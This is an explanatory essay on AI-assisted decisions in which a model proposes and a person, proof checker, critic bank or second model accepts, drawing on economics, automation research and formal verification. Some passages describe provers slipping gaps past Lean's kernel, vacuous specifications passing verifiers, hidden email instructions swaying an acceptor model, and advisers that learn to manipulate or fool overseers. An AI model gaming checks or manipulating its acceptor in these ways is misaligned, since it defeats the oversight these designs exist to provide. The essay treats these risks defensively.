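# Separating Proposals from Acceptance in AI-Assisted Decisions

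## What it means to separate proposing from accepting

Separating proposals from acceptance means that one party produces the options and another has the right to put one into effect. The arrangement is much older than computers. Company managers, for example, draw up plans, and a board of directors approves them or sends them back. In the AI-assisted version, a model generates, scores or ranks the options, and a person, a program or a second model accepts or rejects them. Software teams work this way when a model writes a code change and an engineer decides whether to merge it. Organisations do this to get the model's speed without giving it the decision, but they succeed only if the right to reject options affects what happens.

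### A hiring decision

Suppose 200 people apply for one job. A model scores each application and lists the applicants from highest to lowest score. The hiring manager interviews a few people near the top of the list and offers one of them the job.

The model is the *proposer*. It ranks the options but has no right to put one into effect. The manager is the *acceptor*, and an option needs the manager's approval before it takes effect. The recognised right to approve or refuse an option is called *acceptance authority*.

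A *verifier* is anyone or anything that tests a proposal against a standard. A clerk who phones a university to confirm a degree is a verifier, and so is a script that screens out applicants without a required licence. The manager also verifies by interviewing applicants. But the clerk can discover that a degree is false and still have no say over who gets the job. So when an organisation describes its process as "checked by a human", that person may have the power to reject a proposal or may only be able to report what they find.

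If the manager turns down everybody on the list, the post stays empty, the firm advertises again, or a temporary worker stays on. What happens after a refusal is called the *reversion outcome*, and it determines how much the manager loses by refusing. A manager with a capable temp can be choosy, while one whose team has been short-handed for six months will take a candidate they would otherwise have rejected.

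*Ranking power* is the influence a proposer has through which options it includes, how it orders them, and what arguments it gives for them. The model in the example may drop everyone below a cut-off score, put one name first, and add a line about that person's leadership experience, all without acceptance authority. The manager's right to refuse covers only the people the model puts forward. If the manager sees only the top ten, the other 190 people, 95 per cent of the field, are out of the running without any human having refused them.

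### The steps of a decision

Economists worked out a similar division of roles for companies. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, asked how organisations survive when the people who run them do not own them. The managers of a large corporation spend the shareholders' money, and they may spend it in ways that suit themselves. Fama and Jensen split the decision process into four steps:

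- initiation, which means generating proposals;
- ratification, the choice of which proposals go ahead;
- implementation, the carrying out of what someone has ratified;
- monitoring, which covers measuring how well the decision makers did and rewarding them accordingly.

The same people usually handle initiation and implementation, so Fama and Jensen group these steps as "decision management". They group ratification and monitoring as "decision control". They hypothesise that where the managers of a decision do not bear a major share of its financial consequences, the organisations that survive separate management from control. This requires only that no individual hold exclusive rights of both kinds over the same decision. A department head can therefore propose a budget to the board and also ratify the budgets of the teams below. Auditors apply the same idea on a small scale when they recommend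 that an employee who bills customers should not also receive or record the payments.

In the hiring example, the model initiates by ranking the applicants, the manager ratifies, and the personnel office implements by sending out a contract. The model therefore has a smaller role than a corporate manager, who both initiates and implements. Monitoring would mean that somebody checks a year later how the new employee has worked out and corrects the process. This step is easy to forget when a model does the ranking. It is also difficult, because the firm learns how the person it hired performs but almost nothing about the other 199. The usual rewards don't apply to a model, which has no salary or career, so monitoring has an effect only if somebody retrains the model, reconfigures it or stops using it.

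Fama and Jensen argue that it is efficient for the same people to propose and ratify decisions in a small business where one or two people hold nearly all the relevant knowledge and passing it on would be costly. Ownership protects the business instead, because a proprietor who hires badly loses money. A model loses nothing on a bad hire, so a firm that let its model both rank applicants and send the contracts would have neither the protection of separation nor that of ownership.

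Fama and Jensen support their hypothesis by pointing to large corporations, big professional partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits, which all show the same pattern. This is decent evidence that separation helps with conflicts of interest, but weaker evidence that it helps with honest mistakes, which are the more common worry with a model that ranks job applicants. They also did not measure how often boards turn down bad plans.

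### Levels of automation

Engineers faced the same question when designing machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined how a human operator and a computer should divide control of a remote undersea vehicle. Nobody at the time could build a machine that would do such work alone, so they set out the possibilities between full human control and full automation. Their table ran to three pages, and the short list of ten levels that most people now cite comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The list appears below in paraphrase, with the hiring example beside it.

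| Level | What the computer does | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The manager reads all 200 applications |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | The model lists all 200 applicants |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The model shows ten |
| 4 | Suggests one | The model names one applicant |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The offer goes out when the manager clicks "approve" |
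| 6 | Leaves the human a limited time to veto | The offer goes out on Friday unless the manager stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The manager receives notice of the new employee |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human on request | The manager has to ask who got the job |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human if it so decides | The manager may or may not hear |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human | The manager has no part in it |

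For a manager, doing nothing counts as refusing a proposal at level 5 but as accepting it at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the manager has no right to refuse a proposal before it is carried out.

A model that only ranks is hard to place on this scale. It is at level 2 if it lists all 200 people and at level 3 if the screen shows ten names. If the manager always interviews only the first person listed, the arrangement works much like level 4, although the software and the manager's rights are the same as at level 2. The scale also doesn't account for order. An alphabetical list and a list sorted by score both count as a full set of options, but a busy reader will treat them very differently.

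Parasuraman and colleagues refined the scheme by distinguishing four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. This version suits the ranking model better. The model does nearly all the acquiring and analysing, because it reads 200 applications and the manager reads a handful. It does none of the acting, and its share of the selecting falls somewhere in between, depending on how the manager uses the list. A firm could therefore truthfully describe the final choice as manual even though the analysis behind it is almost wholly automatic. Parasuraman and colleagues also observe that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. In this case, the manager's job becomes judging a ranked list.

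Other researchers think the idea of levels misleads designers. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) returned to the 1978 table and found more detail than the short list preserves. Sheridan and Verplank separated requesting options, getting them, selecting one, approving it, starting the action and telling the human about it, and drew arrows to show which of these functions depended on which. They also limited the table to "a single elemental decisive step". Hiring someone takes several such steps (deciding whom to score, interview and hire), so a level that fits one step may not describe the whole process.

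Johnson and colleagues' more damaging point concerns the ordering of the levels. If the party that gets the options can also filter them, and the party that selects among them has no other way of knowing what they are, it is not obvious which holds the power, even though getting the options looks like the humbler function. When a manager cannot open the original applications, much of the power lies with the model. The number on the scale does not reflect this. To judge a particular arrangement, one has to ask whether the acceptor can see options that the proposer did not put forward.

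### What the arrangement takes for granted

The case for separating the roles rests on the premises that judging a proposal is more reliable than producing one and that whoever has the authority to refuse stays in control. Both are plausible, but either can fail without any change in who formally holds each role.

Judging a proposal is sometimes clearly easier than producing one. Completing a sudoku takes a while, but checking a finished grid takes seconds. The *generation-verification gap* is the amount by which a system or person judges proposals better than it produces them. In hiring, the size of the gap depends on what the manager is trying to judge. The manager can find out with one phone call whether the top applicant holds the required licence. To judge properly whether that applicant is the best of the 200, the manager would have to read the other 199 applications, which the firm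 brought in the model to avoid. And nobody can check on the day of the interview whether the applicant will still be doing good work in two years.

The premise is false when the acceptor lacks the knowledge to judge well, when the standard can be observed only after the decision, or when the acceptor and proposer share a weakness. For example, a manager who is too easily impressed by fluent cover letters will not correct a model that overrates them. In such cases an acceptor adds delay and may make the results worse by rejecting sound proposals. Fama and Jensen's argument depends less on this premise than most uses of AI do. They are concerned with managers who serve themselves, and a board does not need to be better at planning than its chief executive to notice a plan that mainly enriches the chief executive.

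A manager who rejects every applicant prevents a hire, but stopping a decision is different from steering it. Someone with only a veto chooses between the proposals offered and the reversion outcome, which is what happens if they reject them all. They have less control if the proposer decides which proposals they see, if they cannot tolerate the reversion outcome, or if they know only what the proposer has told them. Economists distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from *real authority*, which is effective control over what is decided, whoever holds the right.

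Company boards show how much the separation of proposing from accepting depends on information. Fama and Jensen expect the most influential members of a corporate board to be the company's own managers, because they know the business, and they find it natural for those managers to nominate the outside directors. They think the board can still supervise top managers because it has other sources of information. It hears from each top manager about the others, and it asks lower-level managers about their superiors. They expect the board to protect top managers from reprisals by one another so that they keep providing information. The stock market is a further check, because an outside bidder can buy up the shares and replace the management. A hiring manager who knows the applicants only through the model's scores and summaries has nothing comparable, though reading even twenty applications from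 below the cut-off would be a start.

Fama and Jensen also discuss companies in which one executive seems to dominate. They concede that separation has sometimes broken down in these companies, but conjecture that more often the executive is simply good at working with the company's system of control. Any such arrangement is hard to judge, because a board that approves nearly everything may have a very good chief executive or may have stopped examining proposals closely, and the minutes of its meetings would look much the same in either case.

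### Automation bias and the opposite error

An acceptor can have full information and a tolerable reversion outcome and still fail to use the right to refuse. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and discount evidence against it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces this bias to people either overlooking cues that something is wrong or believing the system's judgement is better than their own. Its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is for the result.

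It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong suggestion, as when the manager hires the first-ranked applicant although the file at hand shows that the licence has expired. In an error of omission, the person misses something because the system did not flag it. The manager overlooks a forged reference because no warning appeared, or never considers an excellent applicant whom the model ranked 140th. Ranked lists are especially likely to cause omissions, since a low position works like the absence of a flag. Omissions are also harder to discover afterwards, because the manager can observe a bad hire at work but not an applicant who has gone to another firm.

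Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, link both errors to imperfect decision aids, which in practice means all decision aids. They also describe complacency, a related condition that occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention. A manager who is filling six posts while running a department is in that position. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. If they are right, a person can have a full formal right to refuse a system's proposals and still not use it.

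The opposite error is refusing good advice, which researchers often call under-reliance or algorithm aversion. The manager rejects the model's well-founded first choice because of a hunch about a handshake. A firm that worries only about automation bias may push its managers into this error, for instance by praising them whenever they disagree with the model.

An invented example shows why the two errors should be counted separately. A model makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are sound and ten are bad. One manager approves the 90 sound ones and refuses the ten bad ones. A second approves all 100, making ten *false acceptances*, which are approvals of proposals that should have been refused. A third refuses ten at random, which on average means refusing one bad recommendation and nine sound ones, and approving the other nine bad ones. The *catch rate*, the share of bad proposals that the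 acceptor refuses, is 100 per cent for the first manager, zero for the second and about 10 per cent for the third. Yet the first and third managers both approve 90 of the 100 recommendations, so a reader could not distinguish them using a log that records only approvals and refusals.

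## Choosing who proposes, who checks and who accepts

Each kind of acceptor lets through different mistakes. In the four arrangements below, the acceptor is a proof checker; a set of critics or a scoring program; a second model; or a person. The arrangements also differ in what the proposer may do, what the acceptor sees, and what happens after a refusal.

### A proof checker accepts

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write mathematical statements and proofs in a language that a computer can check. A Lean proof goes through four steps:

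1. Somebody writes the statement, for example "for every whole number n, n + 0 = n".
2. The prover, which may be a person or a model, writes the proof. It usually consists of short commands known as tactics, such as "simplify both sides" or "argue by induction on n".
3. Lean expands the tactics into a proof term, a full record of the argument in which every step names the rule or earlier theorem it uses.
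4. A small program known as the kernel works out which statement the proof term proves. If it is the statement from step 1, the kernel accepts the proof. If not, Lean reports an error and the theorem stays unproved.

In Lean's logic, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type, so checking a proof is the same kind of task as checking that a function expecting a number isn't given a word.

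Nobody needs to trust the prover, because the kernel checks everything it receives from step 2. The prover may use any method, including guesswork. If an argument is wrong, its proof term breaks a rule and the kernel rejects the term.

For the same reason, the acceptor can handle proofs that no person could read. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long, and mathematicians needed months to verify it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude, working largely autonomously, wrote a Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. The Lean proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

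A dishonest or careless prover can still try to get around the kernel. Lean's placeholder "sorry" lets a user leave a gap in a proof and carry on. Users can also declare a new axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. If the gap or axiom is in an earlier result that the theorem relies on, the editor still shows its tick marks beside the theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore sets out stronger checks. One command lists every axiom behind a theorem, and only three standard ones should appear.

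The reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones and recommends a tool named comparator for high-risk cases. The user writes the statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays the proof term through the kernel outside the sandbox, and checks that the proven statement matches the one in the trusted file. The kernel itself could still have a bug. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second complete checker, which can verify all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original. A user who runs both is exposed only to errors that both programs miss.

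None of these tools can check whether the statement is the one people wanted. A project by Anthropic and the company Theorem, which used Rocq, another proof assistant with a kernel, shows both what a proof can establish and what it cannot. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The statements came from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many inputs to see whether it crashes. This was a good choice because the prover could not pick an easy statement.

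According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof shows that a program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 megabytes. The guarantee applies to a modelled machine that runs single-threaded programs with a fixed memory budget. It doesn't rule out other bugs, such as an image library turning every picture upside down. Claude also patched some of the bugs it found, but a library's maintainers can still reject a patch after the patched code has been proved not to crash.

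Sometimes the statement being checked requires almost nothing. Dafny is a programming language whose verifier checks code against conditions that the programmer writes alongside it. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used another team's published method to have a model write Dafny programs for HumanEval, a set of 164 coding tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs placed no condition on the result, and only 1.9 per cent had a condition tied to a definition in a separate specification. The method's example prompt contains no such conditions, so these figures reflect the method more than the model's ability. They still show that a 99 per cent verification rate does not mean that 99 per cent of the programs are correct.

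Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own pipeline, which rejects any program without a link to the specification. On two sets of tasks, 11 and 15 per cent of the programs that passed still failed hidden tests. They illustrate the problem using a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only a result of zero or more, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it.

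People therefore have to read the statements closely, and this can take longer than producing the proofs. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, engineers at the cryptography company Succinct report that they spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions until a human auditor could read them. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report that their agents at Google DeepMind wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about the code behind the messaging app Signal. These proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to take on trust, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. That leaves people far less to read than the proofs themselves, but 26,000 lines is still a lot, and an AI agent wrote the specifications under human guidance.

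The scope of a proof also matters. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a bug in a Succinct product after a project to verify the product's core components in Lean. The project had proved strong security properties, but only for certain parts of the system.

### Critics or a scoring program accept

Programs can often check parts of an everyday plan, even though few such plans can be written as theorems. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) propose having a language model generate a candidate plan and a bank of critics examine it. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether a trip stays within budget, while soft critics judge matters such as style. Other modules translate the plan into the format each critic needs.

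The plan goes to the user only if every hard critic approves it. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections and sends them back to the model, which tries again. The feedback can be a simple rejection, one error, or a list of all the errors, and some critics can suggest a replacement for part of the plan. People help set up the critics for each domain and fill in missing details of each problem, but Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately keep people out of the repeated attempts.

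They tested this on Blocks World, puzzles about stacking blocks in the right order. GPT-4 solved about a third of the puzzles in one attempt. When an automatic plan checker returned the errors to the model, success rose to 82 per cent within 15 rounds. In a version that disguised the names of the actions and objects, success reached only about 10 per cent, because the model rarely produced a plausible plan. Good critics can stop every plan that breaks their rules, but they can't guarantee that the model will produce a good one, so the user needs a tolerable reversion outcome.

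The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and the title's claim that language models can't plan is out of date. The arrangement doesn't depend on that claim, because the critics provide the guarantee regardless of how good the model is.

The model may also help create the critics. Kambhampati and colleagues use it to help write the domain description that the critics rely on, and human experts correct the draft. For travel planning, they had the model list which critics a plan would need, under light human supervision. If neither the model nor the supervisor thinks of visa rules, a plan that breaks them can pass every check. Whoever sets this up should treat the list of critics as a proposal too, and give it more scrutiny than any single plan.

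A scoring program gives each proposal a number instead of a yes or no. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to rewrite computer programs. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how the system draws earlier programs from a database, a model changes them, and the evaluator scores and ranks the results. Only the top-ranked correct programs go back into the database, with some allowance for variety so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too soon. Little is lost when a program is rejected, because the system drops it and tries another.

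This works well where a score accurately measures success. Georgiev, Tao, Gómez-Serrano and Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) recounts that AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best-known constructions and improved several.

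The evaluator has to capture everything the user wants from a solution. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives a small example in which a program proposes the centres of some circles and the evaluator computes a radius as the score. Nothing else in the loop depends on geometry. If the evaluator did not check for overlapping circles, the search would keep them because they would score best. Mathematicians therefore have to design scores that reflect the mathematics they intend, and they still have to turn the resulting constructions into general proofs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints that guided AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

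In many fields nobody can write such an evaluator. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) names complex biology, clinical medicine, ecosystems and social science as areas that often lack a cheap, clear and low-noise one. Hiring has the same problem, because the score that matters isn't available until two years after the interview.

### A second model accepts

Some proposals require judgement that a program cannot supply, but there are too many for staff to read. Organisations then let another model decide whether to accept them. In Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, for example, a classifier can approve actions in place of the user. In a customer service department, one model might draft refunds while a second checks each draft against the refund policy. The second model would then approve the refund, return the draft with a reason, or pass it to an employee.

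A model can assess things that a fixed rule can't, such as whether a reply answers the customer's question. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore allow language models to act as soft critics, but don't rely on them to judge correctness. In earlier experiments on graph colouring, a puzzle in which connected points must have different colours, they found that GPT-4 was no better at verifying solutions than at producing them. When it criticised its own answers, the results got worse, because it rejected correct colourings and ended up with wrong ones. Current models are much stronger, so those scores have little bearing on them, but a weak acceptor can still reject good proposals as well as accept bad ones.

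Two models can also share a mistake. If both learned from similar text that a refund rule applies in every country when it doesn't, the second will approve the first one's mistake. Choosing a model from another developer may help, though developers train on much of the same material. A better safeguard is to give the acceptor facts that the proposer didn't supply, such as the payment record.

The acceptor also reads what the proposer writes, so a persuasive explanation may lead it to approve a bad refund. Hidden instructions in a customer's email can do the same. The designer can reduce this risk by showing the acceptor the proposed action and the original records, but not the proposer's arguments. However, an acceptor that never sees the arguments may refuse unusual proposals that are sound. Organisations can send refusals to a person if there are few enough of them.

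### A person accepts

The Electron-Ion Collider project at Brookhaven National Laboratory has a detailed design for human approval. *epicprod AI Proposals* covers epicprod, the software that manages the project's data production. A typical proposal is to mark one dataset as replaced by another. The model may propose this but cannot change the record itself.

Each proposal is an exact command with all its details, rather than a description of a change. It goes through three checkpoints:

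- **Submission:** the software tests the command with the same validators that the live service uses, and turns away anything that could not run.
- **Decision:** the software compares the record with its state at the time of the proposal. If the record has changed, the software marks the proposal as stale and withdraws it.
- **Execution:** the software runs the same command that an operator would run by hand, and records the approver as the person who made the change.

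The software calls the model only once, to write the proposal, so the model cannot alter the command between approval and execution. The log records that the change began as an AI proposal, so an auditor can distinguish these changes from the ones people initiated.

The approver sees the command with a comment in a fixed template. Ordinary code fills in the facts, such as how many datasets the change affects, and the model adds a short judgement or nothing. This reduces the model's ranking power, because it can't invent a fact to support its own proposal.

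After a refusal, the record stays as it was, and the model can't repeat the proposal until its inputs change. The approver can grade the proposal "wrong", which counts against the proposer. A refusal without that grade means the proposal was sound but the approver decided against it. If a proposer's share of wrong proposals climbs, administrators can switch that proposer off. A recurring scan withdraws pending proposals and resubmits those that still hold, so a proposal that is ignored rather than refused keeps coming back.

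The amount of friction in approving a change depends on whether people can reverse it. An approver can accept a reversible change with one tap, and the software then offers an "undo" button. For a computing job that has already been submitted, the software offers a remedy, such as killing the job, and makes clear that this won't restore the earlier state. Before an irreversible step, such as publishing a final record, the approver sees a dry run, which shows the command's effect without writing any data.

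But the checkpoints establish only that the command can run and that the record hasn't changed. The approver must judge whether the proposed change is a good idea. The software will execute commands even for someone who approves everything, and bulk approval makes that easier to do. The approver never sees datasets that the scan overlooks. The design document doesn't report how often people refuse proposals, so it is good evidence of how to build the arrangement but not of how well people use it.

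### Alignment proposals built on the same split

AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems act as people intend, have proposed similar arrangements for systems far more capable than a ranking model. They hope that a powerful system with mistaken aims will do less harm if something else decides whether its proposals take effect.

*Approval-directed agents* (Paul Christiano, 2014) describes an agent that estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. An agent with a fixed goal may have a reason to resist correction that would interfere with that goal. Christiano's agent would resist only if it expected the overseer to approve of resisting. But this separates proposal from acceptance less than the name suggests, because the overseer doesn't have to see an action before the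 agent takes it, and the agent acts on its own prediction of approval. It would also favour an action that fools the overseer over a better one that looks worse.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could consist of many services with bounded tasks instead of one agent with long-term goals. One service might design options and others criticise them, while people choose. Drexler also warned that training an adviser to get its advice accepted rewards manipulation, unlike training it to give advice that would work well if accepted. A firm makes this mistake when it retrains its hiring model to increase how often managers pick the applicant the model ranks first.

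*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, applies the idea of a proof checker to actions in the world. It calls for three components: a world model that describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a quantified guarantee, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The image library that turns pictures upside down shows the difficulty on a small scale. People would have to define harm in formal terms, and a proof would not protect against effects that the world model leaves out. The approach is therefore more promising for a narrow system with well-understood physics than for a general adviser.

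Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain observations and answer questions with explicit uncertainty, and would have no goals in the world. It could serve as a guardrail for an AI agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm. The surrounding system would block the action if that probability were too high. The Scientist AI would then be a second model acting as acceptor, designed to have no goals that approving an action could advance. This approach depends on whether developers can train a powerful predictor without also giving it goals, and on whether its estimates stay accurate for actions unlike any in its training data.

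### The pressure to let advisers act

The essayist Gwern Branwen doubts that advisory systems will stay advisory. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) gives two reasons. The first is economic. Human approval takes time, so a trading firm whose staff approve every order will lose to one whose software trades directly, and customers and investors will reward the faster firm. The second is that a system that can choose its own data, calculations and experiments will learn more than one that passively answers questions. On this view, banning a system from acting also makes it a worse adviser.

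The Brookhaven design already contains a small example of such a shift. One of its models matches questionnaires to production tasks, and the software automatically accepts matches of high or medium confidence and notifies people. In the ten-level scheme of Parasuraman and colleagues, this is a move from level 5, where the computer waits for approval, to level 7, where it acts and then informs the human.

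One reply, from Drexler's account, is that customers want particular tasks done, and a service can act quickly within a task without having open-ended goals or authority over anything else. Bengio and colleagues instead expect that people may build agents despite the risks, and they intend the Scientist AI to serve as a check on those agents as well as an alternative to them.

The economic argument also applies more to slow acceptors than to separation itself, because a proof checker or scoring program can reject proposals at machine speed. AlphaEvolve weakens the argument about ability, since its models explore thousands of possibilities without being authorised to deploy the winning program. An organisation can let a model search freely without letting it act on the results.

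Competition doesn't always eliminate slow approval either. The large corporations that Fama and Jensen describe kept their boards through decades of competition, presumably because the protection was worth the delay. But a board makes few decisions, and each is expensive to get wrong. Gwern's argument is most convincing for frequent decisions where errors do little harm, because a person's approval then adds little protection and a lot of delay. An organisation that wants to keep human approval for such decisions should expect constant pressure to drop it, and should decide in advance what evidence would justify doing so.

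### Matching the arrangement to the decision

Who should accept a proposal depends on whether anyone can check it before it takes effect, whether people can undo a mistake, and how many proposals arrive. The hardest case is a large number of irreversible decisions that require judgement, because people can't read them all and a second model's mistakes would be permanent. In that case, the organisation has to change how the decisions are made before choosing an acceptor, for instance by adding a waiting period or splitting off the cases that a rule can settle.

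| Acceptor | Checkability | Reversibility | Volume | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | People can state the requirement exactly, and have reviewed the statement | Suits irreversible decisions, within the limits of the statement | Very high | Code that must not crash on any input up to a set size |
| Critics or scoring program | Rules or a score capture most of what matters | Best if a trial can come before full use | Very high | A travel plan within a budget, or a faster scheduling program |
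| Second model | The decision needs judgement, but the acceptor has independent facts | Mistakes should be cheap to undo | High | Small refunds |
| Person | The decision needs judgement and knowledge from outside the proposal | Can be irreversible, given a preview and enough time | Low | Hiring, or publishing a final record |
| None of these alone | The decision needs judgement | Irreversible | High | Thousands of final benefit refusals a day |

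## Estimating how much power the proposer keeps

The proposer keeps some influence over the outcome no matter who has the right to accept. In simple settings, one can calculate how much, using methods from economics and computer science. The calculations require only a few facts about the arrangement: what happens after a refusal, how often the acceptor knows what the options are worth, and whether it set its standards beforehand.

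### A bad fallback makes a strong proposer

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed local votes on public spending. A school superintendent or a highway department proposes a budget, and the residents vote yes or no. They can't amend the figure or vote for a rival proposal. If they vote no, spending reverts to a level set by law, such as last year's budget or zero. Romer and Rosenthal call the proposer the agenda setter and assume that the setter wants the largest budget that will pass.

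The same reasoning applies when a model makes the proposal. Suppose a company has 100 old servers. A model proposes how many to replace this year, and a manager can only approve or refuse the plan. The manager thinks 40 is the right number and minds one server too many as much as one too few. The model leans towards 90. Ten replacements are already on order and will arrive even if the manager refuses the plan, so the reversion outcome is 10.

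The manager will accept any number from 10 to 70, because every number in that range is at least as close to 40 as 10 is. A proposer that knows this offers 70. If the manager had already ordered 30 servers, the acceptable range would shrink to between 30 and 50, and the proposer could get only 50. In general, if the acceptor's ideal is *a* and the reversion outcome *r* lies below it, the acceptor takes anything from *r* up to 2*a* − *r*. A proposer whose own ideal is above 2*a* − *r* can get only 2*a* − *r*, while one whose ideal is inside the range can get that ideal.

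| Reversion outcome | What the manager accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 10 to 70 | 70 |
| 30 | 30 to 50 | 50 |
| 40 | Only 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 20 to 60 | 60, because nothing higher would pass |

In the first three rows, the manager ends up exactly as far from 40 as if they had refused. The right to refuse protects an acceptor from anything worse than the reversion outcome, but it gains them nothing more against a well-informed proposer.

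Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that proposes to knock down an old bridge and build a new one. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests that the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. But the worse the old bridge is, the more the voters will agree to spend, and if it is bad enough they will approve a bridge that every one of them thinks is too expensive. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal doubted the value of zero-base budgeting, a proposal then before Congress to cut waste by reviewing federal programmes every five years, starting from a budget of zero. Few legislators would let an important programme drop to zero, so the agency in charge of it could ask for more.

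They also found that voters can be better off if the agenda setter may impose a modest tax without asking them, since this raises the fallback above zero. The company could similarly let the software replace 30 servers automatically and require approval only for a larger number. The manager could no longer refuse the first 30 replacements but would end up with 50 instead of 70. So requiring approval for everything can leave the acceptor worse off than requiring it for less, if almost nothing happens when approval is refused. Software that offers a choice between "approve" and "cancel the whole job" puts its user in that position.

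These results assume a single vote, a setter who knows exactly what the voters will accept, no other proposers, and a fallback the setter can't control. If the manager could change the 70 to a 40 before approving the plan, most of the proposer's power would disappear. If the proposer didn't know the manager's limit, asking for 70 would risk a refusal, and the proposer might do better to ask for 60. A proposer that can try again after a refusal has less to lose by starting high. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) extends the analysis to uncertain turnout and to setters who exploit a sequence of elections.

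The assumption about the fallback is the easiest to overlook in an AI arrangement. A model that delivers its plan an hour before the deadline makes the plan harder to refuse, even if nobody intended this. An organisation can also remove its own fallback. If the company lets go of the staff who used to plan server replacements by hand, it will have no other plan to use next year if it refuses the model's.

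The evidence in these two papers is mainly theoretical. Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test using Oregon, where each school district could raise a certain amount without a vote, under a formula based on its 1916 spending. They predicted that districts with a low 1916 figure, and therefore a poor fallback, would now spend more on schools than otherwise similar districts with a high one, but in 1978 they were still preparing the test. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) found that controlling the agenda alone can sometimes be enough to control a group's decision, but left open how wide the range of such cases is.

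### Formal and real authority

Unlike the manager with the servers, many acceptors don't know what each option is worth, and they can lose control even with a good fallback. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a theory of when formal authority comes without real authority.

In their theory, a superior and a subordinate look into several projects that seem identical at first. Each either learns what all the projects are worth or learns nothing. If the superior is informed, she chooses her favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his favourite and she approves it. If neither is informed, they do nothing, because some projects are so bad that nobody would want to choose at random.

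Suppose the acceptor is informed 20 per cent of the time and the proposer 90 per cent of the time. The acceptor then makes a real choice in 20 per cent of cases. In 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of cases, only the proposer is informed, and the proposer's favourite goes through. In the remaining 8 per cent, neither is informed and nothing happens. The proposer therefore has real authority in nearly three quarters of cases, even though the acceptor has formal authority in all of them.

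The multiplication works only if the two are informed independently. A busy manager probably understands the easy cases and lacks the time for the hard ones. The 72 per cent would then include most of the decisions where a second opinion would have helped.

Approving without information can still be rational. Suppose the acceptor's own best choice is worth 100 to them, the proposer's favourite is worth 70 to them on average, and the reversion outcome, doing nothing, is worth zero. An acceptor who approves whatever they haven't been able to investigate gets 0.2 × 100 + 0.72 × 70, or about 70. One who refuses everything they haven't investigated gets only 20. Approving without information makes sense when the proposer's favourites are better on average than the reversion outcome, choosing an option themselves without information would be worse, and further investigation isn't worth the effort.

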